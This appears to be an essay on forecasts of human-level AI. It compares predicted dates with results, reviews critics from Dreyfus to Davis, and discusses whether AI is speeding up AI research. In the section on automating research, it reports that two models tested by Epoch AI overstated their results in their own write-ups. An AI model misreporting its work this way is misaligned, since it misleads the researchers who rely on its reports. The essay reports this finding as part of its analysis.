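The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts the arrival of an "automated coder" that can take over the programming at an AI company, a narrower milestone than human-level AI. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of forecasts, reports that the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave 2028 as his date in the group's April 2026 update. The group explained that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's horizon from 5.5 months to four, and that his colleague Eli Lifland had cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80 percent horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three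 years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Simple extrapolation gives a later date than his. When he made the forecast, the best 80 percent horizon was about 1.5 hours, which would have to double 10.4 times to reach a working year. At four months per doubling, it would get there in the autumn of 2029. Getting there in 2028 would require the doubling time to shorten, for instance because AI speeds up AI research.

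| Forecaster | What is to arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | 2028 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 2028 |
| Metaculus, 2025 | General AI, by listed tests | about 2030 |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Solutions to the remaining problems | about 2035 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
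| Experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |

The investor Nathan Benaich publishes the *State of AI Report* each autumn and grades his own predictions a year later. He counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Jason Lee complains that nobody can grade the new prediction without a definition.

The earliest dates still come from people who volunteer predictions. In November Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported on experts who thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. AI Impacts found that, among older predictions, public statements tended to give dates about a decade earlier than surveys did, which is a reason to discount such reports somewhat.

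### Short-term forecasts against results

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2050, but the same kinds of people have made other predictions whose dates have passed. At the start of 2025, a group of 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. Most of them were fairly new to the field, and half of the group expected human-level machines by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results.

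| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real programs | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly rate of revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

They predicted the benchmarks well but put revenue at half the true figure. They overestimated public worry, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6 percent did.

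More cautious groups did worse. The expert panel predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent at the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, though on a set of problems that changes over time. In the spring of 2026, the experts predicted that the longest 80 percent time horizon METR would report by the end of the year would be 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters predicted 3.5. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

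The panel's median expert also predicted that models would reach an eight-hour horizon at 80 percent success in 2030, and the median superforecaster predicted 2028. The best public model has a 27-hour horizon at 50 percent success. If its horizon at 80 percent is a fifth of that, it is already above five hours and would pass eight in about two months at the recent rate of growth, or about four months at the older rate.

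The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems. Todd thinks AI reached that point in September 2026, with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced in November after he wrote, left no doubt that AI had reached it, about 28 years before the median date.

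Todd, who writes about careers and AI, compared several groups' forecasts over eighteen months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI researchers underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Events moved at 70 to 90 percent of the speed described in *AI 2027*, a pace many readers had thought absurdly fast. Todd also scored his own forecast, which had given a 7 percent chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

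His list consists mostly of benchmarks, time horizons and revenue, for which figures are published regularly. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment in the wider economy by now. On a list drawn from driving and housework, the company heads would have come last by a wide margin.

A good score on short-term forecasts is also only limited evidence that a forecaster's date for human-level AI is right. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could be chance. Forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores but predict dates for human-level AI that are decades apart, because they disagree about how much those scores matter. This is the main disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level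 AI is decades away.

### The forecasts of 2011 to 2013 in December 2026

| Forecast | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Oxford participants: 64.5 percent chance that Watson wins | Watson won a month later |
| Legg: an "impressive proto-AGI" by the end of 2019 | More than two years late |
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents: 10 percent by 2022 | Did not happen |
| Legg: even odds by 2027 or 2028 | Open for a year or two |
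| Oxford participants: 10 percent by 2028 | Open |
| Both surveys: even odds by 2040 or 2050 | Open |

The proto-AGI Legg predicted was a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve a range of simple problems. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022. It was a single network that played video games, described pictures, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm, though it did not process sound. Legg's forecast was remarkably good for one made before AlexNet.

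The missed 10 percent dates prove almost nothing, because anyone who gives an event a 10 percent chance expects it not to happen. The absence of human-level machines today is slightly more informative. The median Oxford participant gave at least a 90 percent chance that they would not exist by now, while on Legg's curve that chance was about 50 percent. This is weak evidence for the Oxford participant's forecast, favouring it by a factor of 1.8, and events in the next two years could easily reverse it.

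The Oxford participants also named milestones after which they would expect human-level machines within five years. One person's list included AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones. AI arguably reached that level at proving theorems this autumn, which would mean human-level machines by 2031. But it is not yet as good at choosing problems and building theories, so the five years may not have started. Others named a working simulation of a monkey's or a dog's brain, which nobody is close to achieving.

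### Whether the move to earlier dates is evidence

The shift towards earlier dates appears in surveys, on forecasting sites and in models based on computing power, which Sarma and colleagues argue makes it a stronger signal. But these methods share much of their data. Researchers, forecasters and modellers all saw ChatGPT's release, and many of them follow METR's time horizons. The AI Futures Project gave METR's faster trend as a reason for its revision. Someone who has already taken that trend into account should not count the revision as a separate reason to expect human-level AI soon.

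A consistent forecaster can't expect to revise her estimate in a known direction. If she gives an event a 30 percent chance today, she may think she is equally likely to say 20 or 40 percent next year. If she is sure that she will say 40, she should say 40 now. A long run of revisions towards earlier dates therefore suggests that forecasters have reacted too slowly to the evidence, though a series of real surprises would look the same.

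Todd's account of his own errors is consistent with forecasters reacting slowly to new evidence. In early 2025 he did not know whether the previous year's faster trend would last, so he placed many forecasts halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. By the end of the year he had stopped doing this, and his forecasts improved.

This does not justify moving every date a few years earlier. Researchers who changed their minds between 2016 and 2019 moved to later dates, and carmakers kept postponing theirs after 2020. Forecasters who have underestimated progress can also overcorrect, as Cotra did in early 2026 when she abandoned a forecast of METR's time horizon that turned out to be nearly right.

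## Arguments for and against extending the trend to human-level intelligence

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who also funded a brain science institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2011) that machines would not overtake people for a very long time. Ray Kurzweil, their main target, replied in the same magazine within days. They disagreed about the "singularity", a time when machines so far surpass people that nobody can foresee what happens next. Kurzweil expected it around 2045. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who set out the idea in 1993, had expected superhuman machines between 2005 and 2030 (Markoff 2016). Most of the arguments also apply to human-level machines, which would presumably come first.

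### Allen and Greaves against Kurzweil

Allen and Greaves accepted that computers would get faster, but doubted that anyone could write the software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines three ways developers could get it, by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these would be possible by 2045, because of what they called the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each advance takes more work than the last. Wladawsky-Berger (2015) quotes their conclusion that at the end of the century people would still be wondering whether the singularity was near.

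They also pointed out that trends such as Moore's law can stop. Kurzweil answered that when one technology reaches its limits, researchers look for another, as they did with vacuum tubes. He compared the overall trend to the behaviour of a gas, which physicists can predict although they can't predict the path of any one molecule.

Kurzweil also thought the brain was simpler than it looks. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes his argument that the genome contains only tens of millions of bytes of information about the brain's design, yet the brain has about 100 trillion connections. At 50 million bytes, each byte has to account for two million connections. He argued that most of the brain must therefore consist of repeated patterns, plus whatever a person learns, and that a machine can learn too.

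*The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) argued that Allen had asked for too much, because engineers can copy a system without understanding it. Cannon was thinking of brain scanning and simulation, which has not worked even for a worm. But he was right that understanding was unnecessary. Developers built language models from scratch without a theory of cognition, and still can't explain in detail how the models work.

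### Davis's assessment in 2012

Ernest Davis, one of the designers of the Winograd test, wrote a more detailed assessment in May 2012, five months before AlexNet's result, titled *The Singularity and the State of the Art in Artificial Intelligence* (Davis, 2013). He collected success rates from the leading research conferences of 2010 and 2011. One program sorted pictures of birds into five kinds, such as ducks and owls, and was correct about 40 percent of the time. Another searched for pictures that matched a phrase. Its results were perfect for "horse and rider jumping", but fewer than one in twenty of the pictures it returned for "dog lying on sofa" were right.

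Davis wrote that accuracy on such tasks usually levels off well below human ability, after which going from 60 to 62 percent takes months of work. He called a 10 percent improvement "spectacular". AlexNet raised accuracy on ImageNet from 74.2 to 83.6 percent, a 12.7 percent improvement by the same measure. Accuracy kept rising for years, and Davis later conceded the point.

Davis had more confidence in a set of questions that require reasoning about the real world. One is whether there is ever a lunar eclipse one day and a solar eclipse the next. Anyone who knows that a lunar eclipse needs a full moon and a solar eclipse needs a new moon can work out that there isn't. Another is whether it is safe to drink milk that may contain bleach, as long as one is careful not to swallow the bleach. When GPT-3 was the leading language model, Davis still expected it to be years or decades before machines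 could answer his astronomy questions. Today's models answer the eclipse question correctly and explain their answer.

| Claim from 2011 or 2012 | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Allen and Greaves: understanding the brain gets harder as it advances | Borne out by the worm and the Human Brain Project |
| Allen: Watson's knowledge is brittle and limited to its field | Borne out in hospitals |
| Allen and Greaves: capable software needs a deep theory of cognition first | Wrong for language, vision and mathematics |
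| Kurzweil: new kinds of hardware take over from exhausted ones | Partly right: parallel chips replaced faster clocks, but supercomputers improved more slowly than he expected |
| Kurzweil: knowledge of the brain will speed up AI | Little sign of it so far |
| Davis: accuracy levels off well below human ability | Wrong within months |
| Davis: without a breakthrough, more computation and data will not bring radical change | Mostly wrong |

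Ridley, a science writer, reported Allen's remark about Watson. The last row is the hardest to judge. AlexNet combined methods more than twenty years old with faster chips and more training images, which is essentially what Davis thought would not be enough. Davis's defenders can reply that the transformer was a breakthrough, and that he had said he couldn't estimate the chance of one. He compared human-level AI to fusion power and the search for extraterrestrial life, as a high-risk, high-payoff undertaking. He also saw little reason to believe that the limits would last another couple of decades, and even less reason to believe that they would fall. Most of the limits he described were overcome in about a decade.

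### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI from the 1960s on, thought that people who argue from recent progress assume what they need to prove. They suppose that AI research has been "inching along a continuum" with human-level intelligence at the end, so any improvement counts as progress towards it (quoted in Melanie Mitchell, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, 2021). Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

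The objection is logically sound, and it challenges step 4 of the argument from recent progress, that this progress is on a path to human-level intelligence. But the same objection would have applied to early rockets, which did lead to the moon. Engineers could tell that rockets, unlike trees, were a way to reach the moon because they knew how far away it was and how much fuel the trip would take, but nobody has a similar calculation for intelligence.

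There is some indirect evidence about whether separate successes lie on a common path. If they do, work on one task should help with others that nobody was working on. Better chess programs never improved translation, but training a language model on more text improves its translation, its programming and its answers to questions about eclipses.

Another test is whether machines have overcome obstacles that critics named in advance. In a 1965 paper, Dreyfus saw signs of stagnation in language translation, game playing, pattern recognition and problem solving, according to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018). Machines are now good at all four. He thought the underlying obstacle was common sense, and models now have much more of it than people expected ten years ago. But he was right about the programs of his time, since today's systems owe almost nothing to them.

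These tests make it more likely that current methods can make much more progress. They can't rule out an obstacle that nobody has noticed yet, and Dreyfus argued that such obstacles had always turned up.

### Exponential inputs and linear gains

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, used computer chess to argue that growth in computing power can produce much less than it seems to promise. His post for Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, includes a chart of the ratings of chess programs since the 1980s. Chess players use the Elo scale, on which the expected score of a player rated *D* points above an opponent is

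*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent has an expected score of 64 percent. Over more than thirty years, the programs' ratings rose in almost a straight line, while the computing power available to them grew by about 60 percent a year and their algorithms also improved exponentially.

Felten argued against an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. He suggested that designing machines might be like chess. If the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of a machine's intelligence, then its intelligence grows roughly as *T* × log *T* over time *T*, only slightly faster than linearly.

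Linear progress is still fast enough to reach human level. Chess programs' ratings rose steadily, passed the world champion's in 1997, and kept rising. Whether gains count as linear or exponential also depends on the unit. The Elo scale is logarithmic, since every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. If a program gains 50 points a year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent rise by a third every year and about 5,600-fold in thirty years.

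The chart shows how much the trend depends on its inputs. Suppose that a system's ability rises by one step each time computation doubles. If training compute grows fivefold a year, ability rises by 2.3 steps a year. If budgets level off and compute grows only through cheaper chips, at 49 percent a year, ability rises by about 0.6 steps a year, a quarter as fast. Genewein and colleagues think abilities could grow in proportion to effective compute, in proportion to its logarithm, or at any rate in between.

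### Scores without a natural unit

Unlike temperature, ability has no unit that means the same thing everywhere on the scale. A rise from 40 to 50 percent on a benchmark may be a small improvement or a huge one, depending on which questions the system newly gets right. METR's time horizon is measured in hours, but these measure the length of tasks rather than ability. The horizon rose from 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an increase of 1.2 doublings that added more hours than all earlier progress combined.

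The choice can greatly change a forecast that names a date, just as Hinton's rule gives different answers depending on whether one adds the last gain again or multiplies by the same factor.

This problem has less effect on the claim that machines will eventually reach human level, which requires only that the measure rank performances correctly. Stretching or squeezing the scale changes the curve's shape, but it can't move a machine from below the human score to above it.

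A more serious worry is that researchers mostly measure what they can score easily. Developers then train on similar tasks, so the measured abilities improve faster than the others. Models are also improving on METR's tests of judgment, which partly answers this worry, but nobody knows whether they are improving as fast there as on software.

Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* that as machines learned more, people's contribution moved, mostly to work that researchers don't measure, rather than shrinking. One example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude announced in November 2026. Its 17 million lines of Lean don't show how Alpöge planned to combine two ideas and guided Claude, so a benchmark of finished proofs would have credited the result entirely to Claude.

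### Starting from other years

Someone making the same argument in 1972 would also have had impressive evidence. In 1957 computers could prove simple theorems in logic and play weak chess. That year Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. According to Hot Air's *When is the Singularity?* (2016), John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", promised his Pentagon funders in the early 1960s that a human-level machine was only ten years away.

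By 1972 a program had played in human chess tournaments, another could discuss a table of toy blocks in typed English, and a robot could find its way slowly around a few rooms. Someone who extrapolated from the previous fifteen years would have expected a great deal of progress by 1987. Instead, governments cut funding after 1973, and the field went through its first AI winter. A review of Dreyfus's book in The New York Review of Books had already described how small early successes had made researchers overconfident.

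People in 1957 were much better at predicting what machines would eventually do than when they would do it. Simon's predictions came true, but late. His chess prediction took 40 years instead of ten. His prediction about a theorem took 39 years if the Robbins problem counts as important enough, and 69 if it does not.

A forecaster extrapolating from the years 1996 to 2011 would have erred in the other direction. Machines beat the world chess champion, crossed a desert without a driver and won *Jeopardy!*, each with a program that engineers had built for that task. The natural forecast was more specialized programs, such as a version of Watson for medicine and perhaps another for law. Few people would have predicted that by 2026 a single system would prove theorems, write programs and explain jokes.

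The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee did expect rapid change. Their 2011 book used the legend of the inventor of chess, who asked for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. By their calculation, as Wladawsky-Berger reports it, computing power that doubled every 18 months from 1958 reached the 32nd square in 2006, and the numbers become astonishing in the second half of the board. They were right that a great deal was about to happen, but their calculation gave no reason to expect it. Each new square in any doubling series holds more than all the earlier ones together, so the middle of the board is not a turning point.

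The argument led to a prediction that was far too early in 1972 and one that was too modest in 2011. Two earlier periods are too few to judge how often it works.

The programs of 1972, however, worked on toy problems. In his 1973 report for the British government, James Lighthill explained that they failed on larger ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. More computing power barely helped. Since 2011 developers have increased training compute by a factor of billions, and results have improved over most of that increase. This is a good reason to trust the recent trend more than the one before 1972, as long as the computation keeps growing.

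### Tasks and jobs

When Hinton predicted in 2016 that radiologists would soon be unnecessary, he was thinking of one task, reading scans. Radiologists also choose which scan to do, talk to patients and other doctors, carry out procedures and train their successors. In a 2025 article in the magazine *Works in Progress*, Deena Mousa cited a study in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. The same year, American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology.

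If a machine read every scan instantly and perfectly, 64 radiologists could do the other tasks that 100 do now. If cheaper and faster scans then led doctors to order 56 percent more of them, hospitals would need 100 radiologists again. Hinton has since explained his mistake in much the same way. According to a profile that accompanies a recorded conversation with him, Khipu AI's *Khipu 2021 Event Series in AI* (2021), he attributed it to the elasticity of demand for healthcare and an incomplete understanding of what radiologists do.

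The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a general argument of this kind in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing methods, developing products and adopting those products, and argue that the last two determine how quickly a technology has its effects. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to rearrange their buildings and the way people worked. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

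The argument from recent progress concerns what machines can do, so slow adoption doesn't contradict it. A machine that met this definition of human-level intelligence could also do the rest of a radiologist's cognitive work, including deciding which scan to order. Cost is also becoming less of an obstacle. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed amount of AI work will fall at least fourfold a year. At that minimum rate, work that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

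Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument that is harder to answer, that some abilities come only from experience in use. Waymo could not learn to handle freeways until its cars drove on them, and it had to keep the number of cars small until they were safe. In medicine, law or management, where mistakes hurt people and results take years, slow adoption would also slow learning. That would leave the trend intact in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check a model's attempts, but not in much of the work that people do.

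### General methods that improve with computation

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave a reason to expect the trend to continue. He had noticed the same sequence in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers first build their own knowledge of the subject into a program. This is satisfying and helps for a while, but then progress slows. Eventually a general method that uses far more computation, either to search through possibilities or to learn from examples, outperforms the program they designed. The lesson is bitter because the researchers' expertise turns out to matter so little.

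Events since 2011 fit his account well. Language models now answer harder questions than Watson did, without any of the more than 100 special techniques that IBM's engineers gave it. They also passed the Winograd test without the hand-coded common-sense knowledge that its designers expected to be necessary.

In the Khipu AI conversation, Hinton describes an example from his own career, involving two learning methods from the 1980s. He thought the Boltzmann machine was much more interesting than backpropagation and more like the brain, but it "never worked very well". Backpropagation, which he found boring and straightforward, took over.

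He also said that, in his experience, radically new learning methods come from small experiments on cheap machines, where a researcher can find out in half an hour that an idea is wrong. At the time, he was testing one such method on his laptop with part of a standard collection of handwritten digits. His experience complicates Sutton's lesson. More computation makes a general method stronger, but somebody has to find the method first, and twenty years of faster chips did little for neural networks before 2012.

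Sutton's rule also predicts only which approach will do best as computation grows, not how good it will get. Scaling laws suggest that each further improvement in predicting text takes many times more computation than the last. Sutton is not convinced that language models are the right general method. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they imitate what people have written instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. Developers have moved some way towards what he wants by training models on problems with checkable answers, where the models learn from their own successes and failures. This training produced much of the recent progress.

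### The breadth of recent gains

The case for extending the trend would be much weaker if each ability still needed its own invention. Suppose twenty obstacles remain before machines reach human level, and researchers have a 90 percent chance of overcoming each one by some date. If the obstacles are independent, the chance of overcoming all twenty is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. If one general method overcomes them all or fails at them all, the chance is 90 percent. Two people who give each obstacle the same odds can therefore reach very different forecasts for human-level machines.

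Recent experience is closer to the second picture. Models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on most others, so Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks into one index. Such an index would not have made sense in 2011, because no program could attempt more than one or two of the tests.

Some of this breadth may come from developers working on many things at once, which can be checked by looking at abilities they have neglected. Epoch AI in effect did this in April 2026 and found that progress had not clearly sped up on the one measure for which developers had not trained much. Robots and reliability on real roads are also exceptions. The obstacles seem to be overcome in large groups, each made up of tasks that people have recorded or a computer can check, and nobody knows how many groups remain.

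### AI speeding up AI research

AI can also contribute to its own improvement, which was not possible in any earlier fifteen-year period. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that this has begun. He points out that AI systems write much of the code at AI companies and increasingly write the tests and check the code.

Whether AI's help with research leads to ever faster progress depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose it takes 12 months to double the efficiency of AI, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. If each doubling also needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7. The total time stays below 48 months however many doublings follow. If each doubling instead needs three times as much work, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows down despite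 the help. Genewein and colleagues call the first pattern hyperbolic growth. They expect practical limits to make growth level off long before it becomes infinite, but say that nobody knows where those limits lie.

Ramez Naam, quoted by the essayist Gwern, argued that research gets harder too quickly for a machine to design one more intelligent than itself. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, Naam wrote, a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only a machine 70 percent as intelligent as itself. The figure is the square root of 2 divided by 2. But by that reckoning the team, with an intelligence of 1, could not have built a machine with an intelligence of 2. If the team's effort was enough for a 2, twice the effort is enough for a 2.8, which is 41 percent better than its designer. Given the same time, the next generations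 would reach 3.4 and 3.7, and the series would level off at 4. Under Naam's assumption, therefore, the gains shrink, but a machine can still improve on itself.

Measurements of how much AI speeds up research are recent and disputed. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, and METR objected to the small sample and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that research would speed up greatly before AI could do all of it. By July, however, a note on METR's site called it plausible that AI had more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers.

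METR's November assessment, based on Anthropic's internal data, found that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Anthropic also had far more computing power, so this does not show that AI caused the speedup. If AI was the only cause, it must have removed at least 47 percent of the time each advance used to take (1 − 1/1.9 ≈ 0.47), which would be remarkable for systems that hardly anyone used for research three years ago.

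AI has so far done badly on tests of the most creative part of research. In October 2026, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found, which the models had not seen. They could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

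AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computation. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original papers' authors graded the results and rejected both.

Two papers and one training method are a small sample, but the results agree with experience elsewhere. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, contributors have credited AI systems with helping on four recent improvements. But people found the deeper improvements, such as a new way of adjusting the weights that cut training time by 21 percent in 2024.

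A division of labour like this limits how much AI can speed things up. If AI did 80 percent of research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only five times as fast. To estimate the real share, Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far current systems automate each one, from 0 to 5. Experiments are a second limit, because agents that think of a hundred ideas a day still have to test them on a limited number of chips. Hinton's half-hour experiments would suit these agents because they need little computing power, but an idea that works on a laptop may fail in a large model.

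The companies have set thresholds for these abilities. Google has two, one for automating AI research and one for accelerating it, and states in its safety documentation that Gemini 4 Argon has reached neither. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated about a 30 percent chance that Google will report by the end of 2027 that a model has reached one of them.
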